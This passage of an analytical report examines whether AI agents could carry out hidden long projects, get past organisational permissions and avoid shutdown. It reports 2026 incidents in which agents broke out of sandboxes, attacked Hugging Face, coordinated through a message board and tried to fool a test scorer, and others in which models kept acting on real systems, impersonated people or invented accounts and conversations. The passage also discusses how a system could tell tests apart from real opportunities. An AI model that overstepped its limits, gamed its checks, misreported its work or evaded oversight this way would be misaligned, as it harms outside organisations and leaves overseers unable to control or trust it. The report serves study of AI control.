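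Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The horizon is then a half-life. For a task of length T and a horizon of h, the probability of success is

p = 2^(−T/h).

Here T/h is 10, so p is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. Tasks would behave this way if each were a chain of smaller tasks that all had to succeed, and if agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord offered the model as a rough description of one set of tasks, and said that nobody knew whether it applied to others.

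METR's curve falls more slowly:

p = 1/(1 + (T/h)^β),

where β controls the steepness. Finding β requires a second measurement, such as the 80 per cent horizon. At that length (T/h)^β must equal 1/4, so β is ln 4 divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two horizons. If Mythos Preview has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, β is about 0.84, and p for the 160-hour project is about 12.5 per cent. The writer Ramez Naam gives the 80 per cent horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That would make β equal to 1 and p about 9 per cent.

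Hamilton (2026) fitted a third curve, the Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to study how long things last. It can be written as

p = 2^(−(T/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The values clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were about 0.37 for people, so people did better on very long tasks than an agent with the same 50 per cent horizon. Fitting this curve to Mythos Preview's horizons of 16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes gives a k of about 0.69.

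| Curve | 1-hour task | 16-hour task | 40-hour task | 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 96% | 50% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.69 | 90% | 50% | 27% | 3% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.84 | 91% | 50% | 32% | 12.5% |

The curves are close for short tasks but differ by a factor of more than 100 at 160 hours. METR thought its suite's measurements were reliable only up to 16 hours, so the figures in the last column extrapolate well beyond the data. Ord warns that the existing results do not show which curve is right for very long or very short tasks.

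Even a perfectly measured curve would not show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's, with β no greater than 1, can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 160 hours on half of all tasks and 4 hours on the other half. Its average success rate would be about 79 per cent at 3 hours 6 minutes and 50 per cent at 16 hours, close to the figures for Mythos Preview. At 160 hours it would be 25 per cent, because the agent would complete half of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones.

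In that example, the agent does not become less likely to fail as it works. The average falls slowly only because the harder tasks drop out first. To predict whether a particular unauthorised project would succeed, people would need to know which kind of task it resembled, and they cannot learn that from an average over software tasks.

Zhao tried to distinguish between these explanations by comparing repeated runs of the same task. He found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task, and some evidence that they do not fall for the five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. His analysis also relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. If the failure rate rises as a task goes on, because early mistakes cause later ones, a long project would be more likely to fail than the half-life model implies.

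Noise in the human times adds further uncertainty. In a March research note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for it could lower the 50 per cent horizons of leading models by about 30 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by about 20 per cent, though both corrections were very uncertain. Applying them to Mythos Preview would raise β to about 1.26 and cut the chance of completing the 160-hour project from 12.5 per cent to about 3 per cent.

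The argument from compounding errors is therefore much weaker than it looks from the half-life calculation alone. A month-long project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would be almost hopeless. A one-in-eight chance would be poor odds for a single attempt, but worrying if the system could try several times.

### Trying again

If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

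1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 12.5 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 74 per cent chance of at least one success. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, ten attempts give about a 1 per cent chance, and an even chance takes about 700 attempts.

Repeated attempts at a task by the same model are often not independent, because the model may fail each time for the same reason. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent.

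This makes retries less useful. Suppose a 12.5 per cent average means that half of all projects are impossible for the agent and each attempt at the other half has a 25 per cent chance of success. Ten attempts would then give a 47 per cent chance of success instead of 74. If the agent instead always completes an eighth of projects and never the others, retrying would not help.

Attempts also stop being independent once a failure alerts people, because they may shut the system down or fix the weakness it was using. Suppose each failure has a probability d of ending all further attempts. If the system otherwise keeps trying, it eventually succeeds with probability

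p/(p + d(1 − p)).

If each attempt has a 12.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of eventually succeeding is 59 per cent when one failure in ten prevents further attempts, and 22 per cent when half of failures do. If every failure prevents further attempts, the chance is 12.5 per cent, the same as for a single attempt. A sudden takeover by one system is closest to this last case.

Many copies could start at the same time, before any failure had alerted anyone, but they would also produce failures faster. If 20 copies attempted the project and one failure in ten raised an alarm, the chance of no alarm would be about 16 per cent. The outcome would then depend on whether a copy succeeded before people responded, and whether they could reverse what it had done.

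### What a hidden aim requires

A hidden aim has to last much longer than a month-long project, which may be over before anyone looks for it.

The aim has to stay the same from one session to the next. That is easier for an aim that training has built into the model's weights, because every session starts from the same weights. An aim that arises during a conversation may disappear when the conversation ends. Even an aim in the weights could change when the developer retrains the model, or disappear when a new model replaces it.

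The system also has to remember what it has done. A language model can use only the text in its context window, the limited amount it can take in at once, and any notes or files its software lets it read. A new session with the same aim but no record of earlier work would have to start again, and it might contradict what an earlier session had told a user. Notes solve this problem, but they also leave a record that people can read.

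Developers test their models before and after release, so a system waiting for a real opportunity to act outside its intended scope has to distinguish it from a test. Some models recognised the simulations in AISI's *RepliBench*. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, but it does not show that a model could recognise every test.

A system that can usually tell tests from real opportunities could still reveal itself if tests are common. Suppose that 90 out of 100 apparent opportunities are tests and that the system classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. On average, it would mistake 4.5 tests for real opportunities and recognise 9.5 of the real ones, so about a third of the times it acted would be during tests. If 99 out of 100 were tests, the share would rise to 84 per cent. Developers can therefore make it riskier for a system to wait for a real opportunity by running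 many realistic tests, provided they notice when a model fails one.

Copies would have to agree with one another as well. Since they share the same weights, they may have similar inclinations without discussing them, but their behaviour varies with their instructions and chance. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 37 per cent. An attack needs less agreement than keeping a secret does. The Hugging Face attack went ahead even though about 500 of the agents did not take part.

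Having many copies therefore helps with tasks where only one copy has to succeed, but it makes secrecy harder. The copies can check one another's work, which should reduce mistakes, but each check is another message that someone could find.

Current agents seem to be better at deceiving people for short periods than at concealing an aim over long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* describes agents that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, either to finish them or to appear to have finished. METR was not aware of any agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, and it found agents weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an adversary. The deceptive and overreaching actions are scope violations, and some involve concealment, but they are not evidence of an aim that lasts from one task to the next. The lack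 of such evidence is only modestly reassuring, because people would also see none if a system were hiding an aim well.

### Whether agents fail consistently

A system with a hidden aim should push events in the same direction each time, while one that is merely unreliable should make different mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these better describes the errors of several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini.

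They gave each model the same question or task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has high bias, while one that picks a different wrong option each time has high variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when all the mistakes are consistent, to 1, when they are all inconsistent.

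Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions might lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual for that question were more incoherent, even though their accuracy was similar.

Larger models were not reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, their errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose slightly. Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards a mathematical target. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target more quickly than they learned to follow a steady path to it.

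Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That is a reasonable inference from their results, but it depends on error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. Suppose a model's total error falls from 0.20 to 0.05, and the variance within it falls from 0.10 to 0.04. Its error-incoherence has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, yet its behaviour varies less. A more capable model could therefore be more incoherent by this measure and also better at carrying out a long plan.

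The experiments measured errors in tasks that researchers had set, with known correct answers, not how steadily a model would pursue an aim of its own. Hägele and colleagues accept that if developers reward the wrong behaviour in training, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

Averaging ten answers reduced the variance to about a tenth of that of a single answer, as theory predicts. A system could use this method to choose a plan. The method is harder to use while carrying out the plan, because real actions, such as sending an email, are often irreversible. An agent often cannot repeat them and average the results.

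### Running a shop

These weaknesses have also appeared in business trials lasting weeks. In 2025, Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's office and gave discounts to staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claude announced that it would stop, but it started offering discounts again within days. It also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist.

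Andon Labs found similar lapses that year when it tested several models on running a simulated vending-machine business. The best models made money in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it forgot an order, misread a delivery schedule or strayed from the task, and then rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to the context window filling up, so more memory alone might not have prevented them.

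A shop can survive mistakes like these because customers complain and the owner corrects them. The same mistakes would be much more damaging to a system that was hiding something, since an invented conversation is likely to make a colleague check. However, these were early models, and newer ones ran the shop better.

### Longer horizons and messier work

The main reply to the argument from compounding errors is that agents are improving quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for METR's November update. At four months per doubling, a horizon would grow from 16 to 160 hours in about 13 months.

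The curves give different estimates of how much protection is lost as horizons rise. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the chance of completing the 160-hour project rises from 0.1 to about 6 per cent under the half-life model, and from 12.5 to 24 per cent under METR's curve with the same β. The half-life model makes long projects look safer at present, but it also implies that this safety will disappear faster, since the chance of completion rises about sixtyfold rather than roughly doubling.

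A 50 per cent horizon is a low standard for work that has to stay secret. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that it does not address reliability. In the half-life model, the 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 per cent one, or 14 minutes for an AI with a 16-hour 50 per cent horizon. The AI would have more than a 1 per cent chance of failing at any step that takes a person longer than that, which is serious if failure would expose the project. If all horizons double every four months, the 99 per cent horizon would reach 16 hours about two years after the 50 per cent one did. Ord calls such estimates deeply uncertain, because the Weibull curve gives a 99 per cent horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does.

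Equal multiples of human time may not add equal difficulty for an AI either. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but the next tenfold increase may not be as easy as an earlier one.

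METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. An unauthorised project would probably differ in all these ways. It would face people and monitoring software, have limited money and computing power, and risk discovery after a single bad mistake. The time horizons therefore probably overstate an agent's chance of completing such a project.

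Time horizons can be much shorter for other kinds of work. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Naam used data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes for OpenAI, compared with the 4 hours he gives for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Part of the gap may come from how METR measures task length, because it times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project could be up to ten times faster.

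METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for good judgement.

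Agents are already much better at long tasks when progress is easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* describes agents that recreated complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would have taken people weeks. The agents could compare their program's behaviour with the original's and correct the differences, so an early mistake did not have to ruin the project. Some parts of an unauthorised project would also be easy to check. For example, an agent that tries to break into a computer can tell whether it has succeeded.

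It is much harder for a system to check whether it is keeping an aim hidden. It may get no signal when someone becomes suspicious, and an investigator has good reasons not to tell it. The system would have to guess what people know and adjust its behaviour without finding out whether the guess was right. Current agents do worst at this kind of work, which gives people a real advantage over both a single system and many copies. It is unclear how long that advantage will last, since better judgement would also make agents more useful and developers are trying hard to achieve it.

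None of this protects people from gradually losing control, because work that they hand over openly does not have to stay secret or succeed the first time. For example, a tax authority might let agents draft its rulings. Each draft may be work that would take a person only an hour, so no agent has to finish a long project or even remember the previous ruling, and the authority can correct bad rulings on appeal.

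## Permissions, isolation and approvals inside organisations

An agent that can finish long projects still works through accounts, networks and budgets that people control. Organisations limited these long before they used AI, mainly to contain mistakes and fraud by staff. A restricted account gives access only to the files and programs a job requires, a principle called least privilege. An isolated network has few or no connections to other computers. A spending cap blocks purchases above a set amount. Two-person approval requires a second person to confirm an important action, and separation of duties prevents any one person from controlling every stage of a process.

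### One request through five limits

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies, and the agent tries to rent $40,000 of computing power from a new supplier. Its account can read the hospital's list of suppliers but cannot add to it, so the agent has to send the supplier's details to the accounts office. Its computer can connect to the hospital's ordering system but not to the supplier's website, so the agent cannot sign up there by itself. The order also exceeds the agent's $2,000 cap, so the ordering system holds it until two managers approve it. If they do, a clerk in another department pays only after someone in radiology confirms that the service has arrived.

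If an AI agent at a hospital orders computing power, five people might have a chance to question the order. Account permissions and network isolation can prevent an action outright, but they rely on software, and a more capable agent is better at finding flaws in software. Skill at hacking is less useful against a manager who asks why the hospital needs the computing power. However, approval takes time. A manager who receives 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and may start to approve them by habit.

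Running many copies of an agent would weaken some limits more than others. A thousand copies that each spent $2,000 would spend $2 million without any manager seeing an order, but a cap on the department's total spending would stop them early. An employee willing to help the agent could approve one stage of a purchase. However, organisations separate duties because some employees are dishonest, and the helper would need accomplices at the other stages.

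### Inherited permissions

The hospital's limits work as described only if the agent has its own account. Setting one up takes effort, so the purchasing manager might let the agent use hers. The agent could then add suppliers, visit any website and perhaps spend up to $50,000 without anyone else's approval. Nothing would stop the same $40,000 order before the payment stage. The hospital's records would also show the manager's name beside everything the agent did, making it hard to tell later who had ordered what.

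The manager might also let the agent handle her approvals, and the second manager might do the same, which would still formally satisfy the hospital's two-person rule. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of bad requests will both miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent. But two agents running the same model are likely to miss many of the same requests, so together they could miss close to 10 per cent.

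Organisations are tempted to grant broad permissions because narrow ones slow staff down a little every day, and broad ones cause no trouble until something goes wrong. AI developers do this too. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* lists "expansive permissions" among the weaknesses that David Rein found when he tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company.

Permissions do little to prevent a gradual loss of control, because it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Each extension of an agent's access may have the approval of someone entitled to give it.

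### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, released in May 2026, was the first systematic study of what agents could do with the access they have inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential details could be published, and then wrote the public report.

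The study covered each company's use of AI between 16 February and 16 March, rather than a single model at the time of its release. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a review at release may come too late to catch a problem inside the company.

METR asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment, in which they run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents are able to take. According to METR's *Progress Report*, the evidence on means included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. Motive is whether agents might attempt such actions. To assess motive, METR looked at known incidents, the incentives that training creates and the companies' own experiments. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour.

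Opportunity is whether an attempt to overreach could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Permissions and approvals mainly affect opportunity, since giving an agent's account fewer permissions doesn't make the agent less skilled or less inclined to overreach.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is good evidence that a sudden takeover could not have started inside these companies in early 2026, at least if the companies were paying attention. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

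The summary by 80,000 Hours makes a stronger claim than METR's own. It drops the word "plausibly" and describes agents as pursuing "their own independent goals". Most of METR's evidence on motive showed agents breaking rules to complete hard tasks, which is not the same as pursuing an independent goal.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant. Until it approved its own information, a company could also leave the study without public notice, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR avoided comparing the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its conclusions. As a result, the report does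 little to show which company gives its agents the narrowest permissions.

METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026 but has not yet published one. In October it published a smaller piece of work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

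### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face came two months after METR's report and began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. But they shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and many used the same login for it. Agents used this service as a message board, and flaws in it gave them access to the internet.

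The barrier between the agents and the barrier around them therefore depended on the same component. Counting them as two independent safeguards would have overestimated the protection. OpenAI's technical report recommends least privilege and several overlapping controls that do not rely on one another.

OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had unintended access to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

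On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had administrator-level control of it. The company took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the breach as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. The failure was organisational as much as technical. Some employees knew about the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. Staff who could have stopped the run in June considered doing so but decided to let it continue.

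The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Some limits at Hugging Face worked. Its systems refused at least one agent's attempts to gain wider access, and the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, which is fortunate because many other organisations run software from the site.

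OpenAI also describes an agent that recognised it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. In the hospital example, the ordering system checks that each approval comes from a manager. The agents had no such check, so any of them could act as the approver. Some agents refused to take part, but their refusals did not bind the others.

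The message board also weakened limits that applied to agents individually. One agent could find a credential and another, working on a different task, could use it. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. Many copies can therefore accumulate access over several runs unless the organisation clears away what each run leaves behind.

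### Anthropic's evaluations and two other cases

After OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, the model reached the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

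Isolation failed again, though for a more ordinary reason. Paganini (2026) explains in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the tests should have taken place in fictional environments, but someone had misconfigured them. A model in that position may at first have good reason to think a real company's website is part of the exercise.

The three models behaved differently once evidence suggested that they were acting on real systems. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded during the hour it was available. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that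 its target was real.

That model's restraint is the clearest example of an effective limit in the Anthropic cases. But it came from one model's behaviour, not from a limit Anthropic had set, and Opus 4.7 carried on in similar circumstances, so it would be unwise to rely on it. Two of the three organisations had not detected the activity.

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two more cases. In one, agents created fake human identities during security tests at AISI and used them for social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information). In the other, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work on their tasks together. From 26 May, some of them edited the wiki under a name that imitated its administrator's.

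Agents in both cases pretended to be people, which matters for any organisation that accepts approvals by email or chat. Requiring a second approver provides little protection if an agent can invent one. Impersonation is harder if approvers must prove who they are, for example with a physical security key.

OpenAI's agents may have used public websites other than the wiki. In a letter carried by Capitol Releases (2026), a US senator asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. The figure comes from the senator's question rather than an investigation, so it warrants some caution.

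### How long discovery took

| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Public disclosure | From start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended internet access at OpenAI | By 26 May | About the same time, by one internal team | August | More than two months |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 days and 10 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | Between 21 and 27 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
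| OpenAI's agents on the German-language wiki | By 26 May | Months before disclosure, according to Moody | Early September | About 100 days |

OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network led to the discovery. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Without that second burst of activity, the discovery might have taken longer.

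The agents worked much faster than the people responsible for them. More than 50 joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and hundreds were attacking Hugging Face three days later. A limit that only makes actions visible is of little use if people take nine days to notice them.

Anthropic's delay was longer, but its cases were smaller. It began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure and had to search more than 140,000 runs. Developers that have not searched their records this way could have similar incidents in them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two companies' disclosures within nine days do not establish an industry-wide pattern, though they show the risk is no longer hypothetical.

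### What the agents were trying to do

The best evidence on why the agents attacked Hugging Face comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, and concluded that the agents did it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

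OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters little here, because on either account the agents wanted to pass a test OpenAI had set them. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Some of the evidence is harder to explain as ordinary cheating. Agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI also found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Carlsmith predicts something like this in his argument for existential risk, because he thinks resources are useful for almost any goal. But the group's goal was still to beat the scorer, and the agents discussed it at length in messages and reasoning that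 investigators could later read.

The tendency behind the attack lasted beyond a single task. During the weeks when agents were using the earlier message board, OpenAI trained the internal model responsible for most of the attack. Attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and training then reinforced them. A tendency to cheat can carry over between tasks in this way even if the model has no hidden goal.

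The Hugging Face attack is therefore much better evidence of scope violation than of a hidden aim. But even an agent without a hidden aim may keep trying after a permission check stops it. These agents worked around one restriction after another for days because they had a difficult task and no acceptable way to abandon it. Organisations need strong limits even if they are confident that their agents have no aims of their own.

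The independent investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so the account of which limits failed comes from OpenAI itself. No outside party has yet confirmed Anthropic's account either. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that METR was investigating the incidents and that companies still have considerable control over what outside investigators can see.

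### Tests and production systems

Mueller wrote in 2025 that behaviour of this kind had not appeared in production applications. The incidents of 2026 do not clearly contradict him. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation, and the models in the Anthropic and AISI cases were also undergoing security tests. OpenAI's agents used the wiki and the first message board while working on tasks, and that board began during training.

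The difference between tests and production is important because developers deliberately remove safeguards to measure how well a model can hack. OpenAI later ran the same kind of evaluation with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. These are the companies' own claims, but they are plausible and support Mueller's view that the setting matters.

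A hundredfold reduction may still leave a large number of attempts. If one test run in 100 led to an attempt (an invented figure), the reduction would cut that to one in 10,000, or 100 attempts in a million runs. Most customers never ask for anything like a hacking task, so the rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, but ordinary use involves far more runs than testing.

The lack of reported cases in production is also weaker evidence than it was in 2025. Anthropic took about three months or more to find incidents in its own test records, and two of the affected organisations had not noticed them. A similar incident during ordinary use might be harder to find, because a customer's agent may have legitimate reasons to contact outside systems.

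Agents that do real work inside AI companies fall between the two categories. Some of the incidents of overreach that METR considered came from companies' private reports. Mueller's claim might still hold if "production" means only products that customers use. That would be a narrow defence, because a developer's internal agents often have broader permissions than its customers' agents, and may run on newer models.

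Tests can also harm people who have nothing to do with them. Hugging Face was running a production service when the agents broke in, and the 15 systems that downloaded Mythos 5's package were real. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. It is too early to know whether that is right. However, the harm was limited partly because the agents were looking for information about a test and had little use for most of what they could reach.

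OpenAI uses the boat-racing game to help explain why the agents cheated. Mueller sees the game as a case of a faulty reward structure that programmers can correct. OpenAI's diagnosis is similar, and it has since changed how it trains its models. In July, however, its engineers found that agents had taken over an internal service. The engineers fixed what they thought was wrong and restarted the tests, but the agents were on the internet again within a day or so.

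## Noticing a problem and switching the system off

If an agent gets past its permissions, people may still notice and switch it off. Several critics of the existential-risk argument rely on this, and on the many earlier points when people could refuse to go further.

### The checkpoints argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that a power-seeking AI system would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, because it would depend on people for its processors, infrastructure and robots. He says "Don't build one" in response to the imagined threat of an evil computer that nobody can tamper with.

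Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also suggested in 2016 that people would notice if computers were trying to destroy them and would start turning the computers off (Gizmodo). He described people chasing an AI from machine to machine until they reached the last one, and dismissed this as the plot of a film. He has since become more cautious. Fortune (2024) reports him saying that people should seriously think about unplugging a system once it can improve itself, and must make sure that it can't counteract the attempt.

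Richards and colleagues add that checkpoints would serve as warnings. If governments began to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction, for example, people would know that the danger was becoming more credible, and could respond then.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and colleagues, combines these remarks into one argument:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after its development had passed several checkpoints.
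2. The checkpoints include the decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction. They also include the chance to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint they reach, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The conclusion is that people can prevent existential threats from a superintelligent AI by making the right decisions at these points.

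This conclusion is modest because it shows only that people would be able to prevent a catastrophe, not how likely they are to do so. They could have several chances to stop the system and miss them all. To answer the existential-risk argument, a sceptic also needs evidence that people would recognise the checkpoints and act on them.

### Which objections assume a superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work. They define a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. Such a system could make money on financial markets, shape public opinion and break into military networks through flaws that nobody else had found. It would expect people to try to shut it down, so it would hide backups in many places or threaten retaliation.

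These objections are fair against someone who grants that a superintelligence is possible, which the reconstructed argument assumes, but they beg the question against Mueller, who denies that superior calculation would bring such powers. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether even a very intelligent system could buy or steal enough computers for its backups.

Other objections in the same paper do not depend on superintelligence. One is that a system could become so embedded in power grids, financial networks and communications that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. Switching off ordinary software can already do this.

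Two more objections concern the decision to build the system. People can refuse to build a dangerous AI only if they recognise that they are about to build one and enough of them agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new models have shown abilities their developers did not predict, and that methods for examining a model's internals can produce plausible but misleading explanations. They also note that no leading developer joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. A sceptic about superintelligence still has to answer these objections, because they are about human knowledge and incentives.

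### Four steps from a warning to a shutdown

To stop a dangerous system, people have to detect the problem, trace it to a particular system, decide to act, and carry out a shutdown that works and has consequences they can accept. Each step can fail even if the others would have succeeded.

| Step | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|
| Detecting | Anthropic could have stopped its tests when its models first reached real companies, but it did not notice for about three months or more. |
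| Attributing | Hugging Face detected the July 2026 attack several days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. |
| Deciding | OpenAI's staff traced a June alert to the right evaluation, but let the evaluation continue. |
| Shutting down | A developer that wants to withdraw a published model cannot reach the copies that people have downloaded. |

If each of the four steps has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, all four succeed only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). Improving the most reliable step does little good if another is weak, so even a perfect alarm won't help if the organisation ignores it.

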